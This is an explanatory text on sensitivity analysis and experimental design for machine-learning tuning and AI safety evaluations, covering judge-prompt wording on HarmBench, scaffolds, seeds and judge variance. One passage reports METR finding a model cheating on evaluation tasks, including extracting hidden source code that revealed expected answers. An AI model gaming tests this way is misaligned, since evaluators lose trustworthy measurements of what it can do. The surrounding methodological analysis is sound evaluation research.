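Single trees and random forests give inactive factors some importance when they split on noise. In GR6J, the forest gave each of the four minor parameters a score of 0.02 even without noise. A Gaussian process without a noise term can also make inactive factors seem influential.

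### Fitting a surrogate before calculating the indices

With five factors and 32 runs, the formula N(k + 2) gives N = 4, which is far too few for estimating Sobol' indices. The alternative is to fit a surrogate to the runs and calculate the indices from its predictions, which take almost no time to compute. If the surrogate has a noise term, its smooth predictions also remove much of the noise.

Iooss and Lemaître fitted a Gaussian process to 100 runs of their flood model, with the cost of the dyke as the output. They calculated the sensitivity indices for five inputs from 70 million of its predictions, then repeated the calculation with the real model. They put the errors below 15%, but by their own figures one total index was 21.0% with the Gaussian process and 25.3% with the real model, an error of 17%. A linear regression on 100 runs attributed 25% of the variance to the river's flow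 rate, whose total index was 48%. The regression explained 70% of the variance, just enough to meet a common rule of thumb for trusting its ranking.

In the material-strength simulation by Francom and Nachtsheim, a surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs matched a direct calculation with two million runs. A direct calculation with 1,000 runs was unreliable, and the direct method became more accurate only after tens of thousands of runs. Both examples used simulators without noise, so a noisy system would probably need more runs for the same accuracy.

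A surrogate's errors carry over into the sensitivity indices. If the surrogate misses an interaction, the indices will miss it too, however many predictions are used to compute them. Testing the surrogate on runs left out of the fit can reveal some of these errors. In the flood example, the Gaussian process explained 99% of the variance in the left-out runs.

When even a surrogate needs too many runs, Francom and Nachtsheim suggest Morris's method or a screening design. On their ten inputs, Morris's method found the three most important in 44 runs. A *definitive screening design* found the same three in 25 runs, along with the two largest interactions. This design tests each factor at three levels and pairs each run with its mirror image, with high and low levels swapped. The pairing keeps main effects from being aliased with two-way interactions.

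A balanced two-level experiment gives approximate Sobol' indices with no extra runs. Dividing each squared effect by the sum of all squared effects gives its share of the variance. In Sengupta's sixteen combinations of training choices, experts account for about two thirds of the variance and Muon for 18%. The gate has a first-order share of 0.02% and a total share of about 1.5%, so nearly all of its small influence comes through interactions. These shares assume that interactions among three or more choices are negligible.

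### Functional ANOVA and random forests

Machine-learning researchers often have hundreds of training runs left over from tuning, which were chosen to find good settings rather than to measure each setting's importance. In 2014 Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced a way to rank settings by importance from such data. Their method fits a random forest to the runs and applies *functional ANOVA*, the variance decomposition used to define the Sobol' indices, to the forest's predictions.

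This is easy to calculate because a tree predicts a constant value within each rectangular block of settings. To find the average prediction at one value of a setting, the computer averages over the blocks at that value and weights each by its size. Suppose two settings, x and z, both range from 0 to 1, and a tree makes these predictions:

| | z below 0.5 | z above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
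| x above 0.5 | 20 | 40 |

The average prediction is 10 for low x and 30 for high x, and 15 for low z and 25 for high z. The predictions have a total variance of 150, of which x accounts for 100, z for 25 and their interaction for 25. The first-order shares are therefore 67% for x and 17% for z.

The ordinary importance score of a tree or forest adds up the reductions in the sum of squares, so it depends on where the runs were. With runs spread evenly over the four blocks, the score is 67% for x and 33% for z, because the whole interaction is counted toward z. But a tuning program concentrates its runs on settings that look promising. If 90% of the runs had high x, the tree would split on z first and the scores would be 36% for x and 64% for z, reversing the ranking even though the response is the same. Functional ANOVA would still give 67% for x and 17% for z, provided that the forest had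 learned the response correctly from the few runs with low x.

A single forest can rank the factors differently depending on how their importance is scored. Another common score measures how much shuffling one factor's values worsens the predictions. For river flow in SimplyP, Newman and colleagues found that this score and the sum-of-squares score put the two leading parameters in opposite orders.

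### Three measures applied to the same tuning data

In *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, Hostetter and Chi (2025) trained networks to perform seven tasks in the video game DOOM. A neuro-fuzzy network is a neural network that represents what it has learned as if-then rules. They tuned twelve settings and ranked them with functional ANOVA, the sum-of-squares score from a forest, and a newer measure, PED-ANOVA. The table shows five of the settings for a task in which the player dodges fireballs.

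| Setting | Functional ANOVA | Forest score | PED-ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sample the rules at random | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Limit on which rules to sample | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Amount of randomness in the sampling | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Number of rules | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Learning rate | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Functional ANOVA ranks random sampling first, but PED-ANOVA assigns it almost no importance. Kendall's W for the three rankings ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 across the seven tasks and was statistically significant in only three. Three random rankings would have an average W of 0.33, so the agreement is modest.

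Hostetter and Chi conclude that the measures rank settings by different criteria. Functional ANOVA ranks them by how much they change performance over the whole range, including the parts where training fails. The forest score ranks them by how much they contributed to the forest's fit to these particular runs. PED-ANOVA ranks them by how well they distinguish the best runs. Hostetter and Chi chose PED-ANOVA because they wanted to know what makes a good network better.

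PED-ANOVA works by comparing distributions. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, give its formula, which in the simplest case compares the best tenth of the runs with all of them:

D = ∫ (p_best(x)/p_all(x) − 1)² p_all(x) dx

Here p_all is the distribution of one setting over all the runs, and p_best is its distribution over the best tenth. Each setting's importance score is its D divided by the sum of D over all settings. If an option is on in half of all runs and in all of the best tenth, D is 1. If the tuning program had switched the option on in 95% of all runs because earlier runs with it did well, D would be only 0.05, even though the option matters just as much. Hostetter and Chi's program also sampled promising settings more often, which may partly explain the low score for random sampling.

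The formula scores each setting separately, so it can miss interactions. For example, two options may each be on in half of all runs, while half of the best runs have both on and the other half have both off. Each option is then also on in half of the best runs, so both score zero even though their combination decides the result.

Settings that apply only under certain conditions cause another problem. A filter's threshold, for example, has no effect when the filter is off. Baba and colleagues show that the original PED-ANOVA can credit such a threshold with the effect of switching the filter on. Their version counts only the variation among runs in which the setting is active. Two of the sampling settings in the DOOM study, the limit and the amount of randomness, apply only when random sampling is on, so their scores may include some of the effect of turning it on.

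A safety team that wants to know which settings lead to unusually many harmful answers can apply the same formula to the worst tenth of the runs instead of the best tenth, and the ranking may be quite different. With only 32 runs, though, a tenth is three runs, which is too few to estimate a distribution, so a model fitted to all 32 would be a better basis for the ranking.

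## How judge wording and test conditions change measured safety

Changing the settings of a safety test can change the score even if the model stays the same. These settings include the judge's instructions and whether the model picks from a list of answers or writes its own. An experimenter can treat them as factors and measure their effects with the designs already described. Varying judge settings often takes less compute than varying training choices, because the experimenter can save the model's answers and score them again.

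Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, did this with HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. Zhang collected one answer to each request from six language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under twelve different prompts, about 28,800 judgements in all. Every prompt defined harm in the same way, as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The prompts differed in three respects:

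- Structure: an atomic prompt tells the judge to split the answer into claims and check each one, while a holistic prompt asks for a single overall verdict.
- Framing: an identity prompt gives the judge a role, such as senior safety evaluator, while a neutral prompt only states the task.
- Wording: each combination of structure and framing has three versions (v1, v2 and v3) that are meant to be equivalent.

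The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful, averaged over the six models.

| Prompt | v1 | v2 | v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, identity | 6.6 | 5.7 | 15.8 | 9.3 |
| Atomic, neutral | 10.2 | 8.9 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Holistic, identity | 12.9 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Holistic, neutral | 14.5 | 9.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 |
| Average | 11.0 | 8.4 | 17.0 | 12.2 |

Holistic prompts average 13.6% and atomic prompts 10.7%, so the main effect of structure is 2.9 percentage points. Neutral prompts average 12.9% and identity prompts 11.4%, a main effect of 1.5 points.

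Rewording moved the results more. In Zhang's study, the largest swing between wordings within a single row of the design averaged 10.8 points across models. Across all twelve prompts, the largest swing was 24.2 points, for DeepSeek V3, whose harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

Comparing 10.8 points with 2.9 exaggerates the contrast, though, because 10.8 is the widest gap in any row and 2.9 is a difference between two averages. The column averages are closer to a like-for-like comparison, and there v3 is more than 8 points above v2, still nearly three times the effect of structure.

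### Three wordings out of many

A judge's designer can choose between an atomic and a holistic prompt, so the difference between those two levels matters in itself. Hardly anyone needs to know about the specific wordings v1, v2 and v3, since the next team will write its own prompt. Statisticians call structure a *fixed factor* and wording a *random factor*, because the wordings represent a larger population of possible prompts.

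This changes what counts as noise. To claim that holistic prompts generally give higher rates, Zhang would have to show that the difference is large compared with the variation between wordings. Within the rows of the table, the standard deviation between wordings is 4.6 points. If the twelve prompts are independent samples, the formula for a balanced design gives the standard error of each main effect:

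√(4s²/N) = √(4 × 4.6²/12) = 2.6 points

The effect of structure is then 1.1 standard errors from zero, and the effect of framing is about 0.6. More requests would make each of the twelve rates more precise, but there would still be only twelve prompts. Zhang would need about 40 prompts, or ten per row, for a difference of 2.9 points to be two standard errors from zero.

The prompts may not be independent, because v3 gives the highest rate and v2 the lowest in all four rows. If the labels were arbitrary, all four rows would share the same order with a probability of 1 in 216. It therefore makes sense to compare structures within each wording. The holistic prompts give higher rates in all three wordings, by 5.3 points in v1, 2.3 in v2 and 1.1 in v3, but three differences are too few to rule out an average of zero over other wordings.

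Zhang suggests that v3 is stricter because it describes the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist". That can't be the whole explanation, since the neutral v3 prompts assign no role. For example, DeepSeek V3 scored 21.1% with the neutral v1 prompt "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with its v3 counterpart, "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". The cause may be something the v3 message templates have in common, but the paper's appendix prints these system prompts without their templates.

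### Which comparisons the wording changes

Using the same judge prompt for every model does not guarantee fair comparisons, because the wording affects some models' rates far more than others'. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across the twelve prompts, so the gap between it and DeepSeek V3 ranged from 10 to 32 points, although DeepSeek V3 was always the worst of the six models.

The order of the models changed less than the gaps. On average, two prompts disagreed about fewer than one of the fifteen pairs of models. To see which pairs were unstable, Zhang drew 1,000 new samples of requests from the original 400, with replacement, and counted how often at least two prompts put a pair in opposite orders:

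| Pair | Samples in which the order flipped |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% |

Zhang says MiniMax M2 consistently ranks as the safest model, but the last row contradicts this. In the original data, MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate under eleven prompts and tied with GPT-4.1 under the remaining one.

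The flips in ranking between GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 depend on the structure of the prompt. Sonnet 4.6 had the lower rate under all six atomic prompts, by 2 to 7 points, but the two models were nearly level under the holistic prompts. MiniMax M2 scored lower with holistic prompts than with atomic ones, the reverse of the average effect. Sonnet 4.6 also judged its own answers, which may have biased its ranking.

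Most of the variation came from the 100 copyright requests, for which the harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. The rate varied by 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological harm, 3.5 for cybercrime and 3.1 for other illegal activity. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and a definition of harm based on actionable information doesn't resolve this.

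Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so its swing alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. The other categories together can move it by less than 3. Wording therefore matters much less for a team concerned with cyberattacks than the headline figure of 24.2 points suggests. Cybercrime's average rate was 15%, so it had room to move in both directions. Harassment showed no swing, but only because the judge marked none of those answers as harmful.

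These category figures need checking because they imply an overall average of 9.4%, while the main results average 12.2%. A separate check on unreadable verdicts also gives GLM-5 a swing of 6.4 points, compared with 18.6 in the main results. Zhang may have used different sets of judgements for different parts of the paper.

Zhang had no human labels to compare with the verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether 13% or 37% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3. A stricter prompt might catch real harm that the others miss, or it might flag harmless answers. With only one answer per request, the experiment also can't show how much the rankings would change if the models answered again.

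### When the judge and the wording change together

In a supplementary experiment, Zhang used three judge models but gave each one different prompts. GLM-5 judged with all the v3 prompts, and the other two judges divided v1 and v2 between them. This *confounds* the judge model with the prompt version, which is the same problem as aliasing in a fractional design.

The main experiment helps here, because Sonnet 4.6 had already judged with every prompt:

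| Judge | Prompts | This judge's rate | Sonnet 4.6's rate in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | atomic, v1 and v2 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | holistic, v1 and v2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5 | all v3 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With the prompts held fixed, GLM-5 and the other judge both give rates about 3 points lower than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also looks the most lenient in the third column, but GLM-5 looks by far the harshest there because it had the strictest wordings.

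This pairing also makes it hard to accept Zhang's conclusion that wording matters about as much as the choice of judge. A fairly lenient judge was given the strict wordings, so the two effects partly cancelled. A better plan, with the same number of evaluations, would have given each judge one wording from each of the four rows, in rotation, so that every judge was tested with both structures, both framings and a mixture of wordings.

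### Scaffolds and answer formats

Many products don't send a question straight to a model. They use a *scaffold*, which is software that adds steps such as tool use or a second opinion. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared direct questions with three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first copy can then revise.
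- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results.

Gringras tested six models on 2,617 items under each of these four setups, which gives 62,808 combinations, and analysed the 60,112 answers left after exclusions. The items came from four benchmarks covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), *sycophancy* (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether a model refuses the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench).

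Overall, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Before collecting data, Gringras had chosen 2 points as the smallest change that would matter. Both of the smaller effects were statistically significant, but their intervals lay entirely within 2 points of zero. This is good evidence that the average effects are small, whereas a non-significant result alone could also come from too little data.

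A small average can still hide large effects on individual models. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted sycophancy.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

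The last row alone is not enough to conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy. The effect of map-reduce also depends on the benchmark. It lowered the score by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA but raised it by 8.4 points on the refusal benchmark.

Part of the loss came from the test format. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split a question, the calls that handled the parts rarely received the answer options. Gringras tested a version that passed the options along, using 200 items from TruthfulQA and BBQ with five models. Of the 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe with direct questions, 681 with map-reduce and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored, so restoring them recovered about 60% of the loss. Recovery ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4 Maverick. The new version also told the model to consider the options, which may have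 contributed to the recovery.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. Open-ended scores were higher by 19.6 points for sycophancy, 5.7 for TruthfulQA and 4.8 for BBQ. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they were 9.2 points lower. GPT-5.2 led on sycophancy with multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 led with open-ended answers.

Format and scoring are confounded in these figures, as Gringras acknowledges. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Scoring the saved multiple-choice answers with the same language model would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring method.

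The scoring method can change the size or direction of a measured effect. Gringras rechecked five exploratory findings with a rule that looks for refusal phrases, and the rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of them. For instance, it turned a rise of 3.6 points on borderline requests to DeepSeek into a fall of 14.2 points. In a side experiment, a program that searched answers for a capital letter sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. The measured gap between two commercial scaffolds was 48 points, and it shrank to 15 after Gringras fixed the program.

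Gringras reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance and the scaffold only 0.5%, and concludes that how one measures safety matters more than scaffolding. The variance shares only weakly support this conclusion. The benchmarks test different things, and their direct scores range from 34% to 91%, so a large share for the benchmark is almost inevitable. The scaffold's share is tiny even though it includes the 7.3-point loss from map-reduce.

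Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which may also have biased the results. Excluding Opus 4.6 reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Do accuracy and safety respond alike?

A team could skip the safety test and measure only accuracy, which is usually easier, if the two always moved together. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by running 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 answers.

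A radiologist marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. Choosing one of these counts as a high-risk error. If the model also gives much the same answer when asked repeatedly, the error counts as dangerous overconfidence. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
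|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Explanation by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| The same with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

The paper's title overstates the divergence. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so high-risk errors mostly rose and fell with total errors.

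The clearest exception is the step from a single search to a multi-step search. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but dangerous overconfidence also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. High-risk errors rose by 0.7 points, which is between one and two questions per model and could easily be chance. A team that chose the multi-step search for its accuracy could therefore end up with more errors that the model repeats consistently, which are harder to catch by asking it again.

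Wind and colleagues also report that the condition explains 43% of the variance in accuracy and 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, compared with 9% and 8% for the model family. They conclude that safety depends more on deployment than on the model. But the radiologist wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers, which no real deployment could match. Without the two conditions that use these explanations, the variance between conditions would fall by about 95% on both measures, and the model family would explain more of the variance than the condition. As with the parameter ranges in the environmental simulators, the levels included in an experiment can change which factor ranks first.

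The 43% also can't be compared with the 0.5% that Gringras found for scaffolds. Gringras analysed individual answers, while Wind and colleagues analysed averages over 200 questions, which removes most of the variation between answers.

Measured error rates also depend on who labels the options. When a second radiologist labelled the same options, the two radiologists agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The second radiologist marked more options as high-risk, so using those labels would have raised the error rates.

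### Counting answers that don't fit the categories

Every test needs a rule for results that are neither clear successes nor clear failures. In the scaffolding study, some of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers were unreadable. ReAct lowers Gemini's score by 1.6 points if those answers count as unsafe, but raises it by 0.6 points if they are left out.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered a much larger version of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code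 that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes the model would have solved all of them honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that carry most of the information about a long time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range the test covers.

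METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so different instructions might change the estimate even under the same scoring rule.

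## Dividing a budget among seeds, test items and repeats

A team can spend its budget on more training seeds, more test items or repeated tests of the same model. Each reduces a different part of the noise, so the best split depends on which part is largest. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the parts separately for two small programs trained by reinforcement learning.

Reveron-Fonseca trained two types of neural network to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps, using 30 seeds for each type. The task took place on a 7 × 7 grid in XLand-MiniGrid, a simulated world with randomly generated maps, and the networks could see only part of the grid. An LSTM keeps a memory from step to step, while an MLP uses only its current view. Every trained network was tested on the same 64 maps. The LSTMs succeeded in 84.0% of attempts and the MLPs in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points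 with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5.

### Seeds, maps and evaluation noise

Reveron-Fonseca then tested each network three more times, with the same weights and maps but new random numbers for choosing actions. The analysis treats the result of one attempt as a sum:

y = μ + seed + map + (seed × map) + noise

Here μ is the overall average, and each of the other terms varies at random. The variance of each term is a *variance component*. The method comes from *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, where pupils, questions and examiners all add to the variation in marks. For S seeds, M maps and R tests of each network, the average score has variance

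Var(ȳ) = V_seed/S + V_seed×map/(SM) + V_noise/(SMR) + V_map/M

V_seed measures how much networks trained from different seeds really differ. V_seed×map is large if some networks do better on some maps and others on different ones. V_noise is the variation when the same network repeats the same map, and V_map measures how much the maps differ in difficulty. The map term cancels in a comparison of two programs on the same maps. These are the estimates for the MLP:

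| Component | Estimate | Contribution to one network's score on 64 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.0184/64 = 0.0003 |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 0.1313/64 = 0.0021 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 0.0911/64 = 0.0014, the same for every network |

Noise is the largest component of variance for a single attempt, but averaging over 64 maps shrinks it enough that the seed component becomes the largest. Noise then accounts for 37% of the variance between MLP networks, 16% between LSTM networks and 25% for the gap between the two types. Detecting a true gap of 10 points with 80% probability takes 11 pairs of networks if each network is tested once, or 9 if each is tested three times. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes 43 pairs.

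Many researchers summarise training with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the network has learned the task. Reveron-Fonseca counted the task as learned if a network scored above a threshold twice in a row during training. Noise accounts for 76% of the variance in this verdict, and replaying the saved networks changed it for eight of the 30 LSTMs. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often the two types of network learn the task would take 93 pairs.

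More seeds don't help with claims about new maps. For the MLP, the map term alone gives an interval of ±7.4 points, and narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 140 maps, regardless of the number of seeds.

These calculations show how precisely the experiment measured the gap, but not what caused it. The LSTM was four times the size of the MLP, and it could count steps. Counting is useful in this task because each attempt ends after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with every step. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained more networks, some of which received the step number as an extra input, and tested them on 64 new maps:

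| | Without the step number | With the step number |
|---|---|---|
| Small MLP | 61.9% | 90.7% |
| MLP of the LSTM's size | 65.1% | 91.7% |

The LSTM reached 95.0%. Adding the step number raised the MLP's score by 28 points on average and extra size raised it by 2, with almost no interaction between the two. Erasing the LSTM's memory at every step lowered its score to 67.0%, and giving that version the step number raised it to 91.5%. Reveron-Fonseca concludes that most of the apparent memory advantage came from access to the time.

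The evidence for this is good, at least on this one task. The plan was to credit memory only if the LSTM beat a large MLP that was given the step number by at least 15 points, and it led by 3.3. Reveron-Fonseca added three groups after seeing some results (the large MLP without the step number, and the small MLP and the memory-erased LSTM with it), but the effects of the step number are far larger than the noise. A version of the task whose reward doesn't depend on time would show whether the shrinking reward is the reason.

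### How many tests for each training run

Suppose a training run costs c_t and a test of the trained model costs c_e. Let s_t² be the variance between training runs and s_e² the variance between tests of the same model. With n training runs and m tests of each, the average has variance

s_t²/n + s_e²/(nm)

and the total cost is C = n(c_t + mc_e). Substituting n = C/(c_t + mc_e) gives

(s_t² + s_e²/m)(c_t + mc_e)/C = (s_t²c_t + s_e²c_e + ms_t²c_e + s_e²c_t/m)/C

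Only the last two terms in the parentheses depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √((c_t/c_e)(s_e²/s_t²))

If training costs 100 times as much as a test and the variance among tests is four times the variance among training runs, m is √400 = 20 tests per model. The budget C doesn't appear in the rule, so a team with more money should add training runs and keep m the same. If the rule gives less than 1, each model needs only one test.

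The next table shows the variance for other choices of m in this example, as a multiple of the lowest achievable with the same budget.

| Tests per training run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative variance | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.07 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.4 |

Choosing a value of m that is wrong by a factor of two raises the variance by only 7%. Since the best m is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the variances, the estimate of that ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of four to cause such an error, so a small pilot is usually enough to choose m.

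The rule also applies to a balanced factorial experiment. With N training runs in total, the variance of a main effect is 4(s_t² + s_e²/m)/N, and the same m minimises it. The training runs can use different combinations of settings, so the team doesn't have to repeat any combination to benefit.

In the XLand experiment, training one network of each type took about 11 minutes, and replaying both took about 40 seconds. For the gap in success rates, s_e² is a third of s_t², and the rule gives between two and three tests per network. Running three tests instead of one would save about a tenth of the computing time. For the yes-or-no verdict, the rule gives seven tests, which would reduce the number of pairs from 93 to 33 and the computing time from about 18 hours to nine.

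The value of s_e² should describe the test exactly as the team will repeat it, which usually means with the same prompts each time.

### Seeds in safety fine-tuning

Safety scores can also vary a lot between training seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary instructions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They repeated each setup with five seeds and measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. The compliance rate varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through the Dolly dataset, ranging from 73% to 82% across seeds.

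That range includes randomness in the answers, which the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The range of five normally distributed values averages 2.3 standard deviations, so 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9. With a fixed set of 440 requests and a rate near 78%, sampling the answers contributes a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. Seeds therefore seem to matter more than sampling here. Even if fine-tuning cost 100 times as much as a test, the rule would give no more than about six tests per model. These figures are rough, and they probably overstate the seeds' usual effect because this was the most extreme of many cases.

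Fraser and colleagues found a substantial rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning with every seed, so one seed would have been enough to detect the rise, but not to compare two remedies that differ by a few points. The study's 150 saved models come from only 30 training runs, each saved five times. The five versions from one run share a seed, so they can't replace five independent runs.

### Fixed models: new items before repeats

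When the model is already trained, the choice is between test items, prompt wordings, judges and repeated calls. Messing extends the variance formula to these cases. For N items, P wordings, J judges and R repeats, its main terms are

V_item/N + V_wording/P + V_judge/J + V_item×judge/(NJ) + V_wording×judge/(PJ) + V_repeat/(NPJR)

The third and fifth terms don't contain N, so more items can't reduce them. This matters in Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in which three judges scored 141 answers from four language models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the average score's variance, the interaction of items and judges for 16.7%, and the interaction of wordings and judges for 12.4%. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, whereas Zhang found large swings from wording on HarmBench.

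These shares appear to describe the full experiment, which averaged over three judges and five wordings. If so, the judge terms in the formula account for roughly 90% of the variance in a test with one judge and one wording, and even unlimited items would lower that test's standard error by only about 10%. Using three judges and three wordings lowers it by 49% but takes nine times as many judgments. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of everything takes 120 times as many judgments as the test with one judge and one wording, and lowers the error by only another 5%.

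Three judges are too few to estimate the variance between judges well. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the three judge terms together made up between 68% and 83% of the variance, so the conclusion that judges contribute the most variance is more reliable than the exact shares. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work.

Messing's analysis of MMLU gave the opposite priority. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and wording for 2.7%. Messing compared three ways of spending a fixed number of calls on a pool of 200 questions:

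- Asking each question three times gave errors between 1.6 and 2.4 times those of the guided plan.
- Asking each question once stopped improving when the questions ran out.
- The guided plan also started with new questions, then asked them again in different wordings. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of asking each question once.

The halving therefore comes from calls that the second plan could not use. A team with thousands of questions left would gain little from rewording them.

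The allocation rule explains why adding new items is usually better than repeating calls on existing ones. Here an item takes the place of a training run, so c_t is the cost of obtaining an item. If items are already available, c_t is zero and one call per item is best. If writing and checking a new prompt costs as much as 50 calls, and results vary about as much within a prompt as between prompts, the rule gives √50, or about seven calls per prompt.

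### When more test items stop helping

A judge who marks every model one point too low doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking suffers when a judge favours some models over others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied this with about 350,000 judgements of 42 systems (14 language models with three prompts each). He measured *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited items, it approaches

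V_system/(V_system + V_system×judge)

This ceiling doesn't depend on the number of items, so adding more can't raise it. The table shows the ceiling for four sets of items. The third column adds a weak judge, an old one, and a duplicate reached through a different provider.

| Items | Six current judges | All nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Screened by Anand for telling systems apart | 0.93 | 0.75 |
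| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 |

When Anand used MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, which supply some reference answers, either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77 items reached the target reliability of 0.75. With one judge, reliability could not exceed 0.798 however many items were used, so it could not reach the common standard of 0.8. Using two judges halves V_system×judge, which raises the limit to 0.89.

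The ceilings also depend on which systems are compared. Anand's panel included models from 2024, and systems differ less when only the best current models are included. A team choosing between two similar models should expect a lower ceiling than the table shows.

Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this result is based on only 11 systems. It also introduced a bias, since a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias.

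Anand also found that 99.8% of his repeated judgements were initially exact copies, because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored the earlier replies. This made the repeat noise look like zero. Anyone estimating V_repeat should check that each call produces a fresh answer.

### Giving each judge an equal share

The judge terms are even larger for a score that must meet a fixed limit, because a judge's general strictness then matters too. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and judge all the answers, including their own. With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in every model's score. Qwen 2.5 7B came last in the panel's ranking but tied for first when it was the judge.

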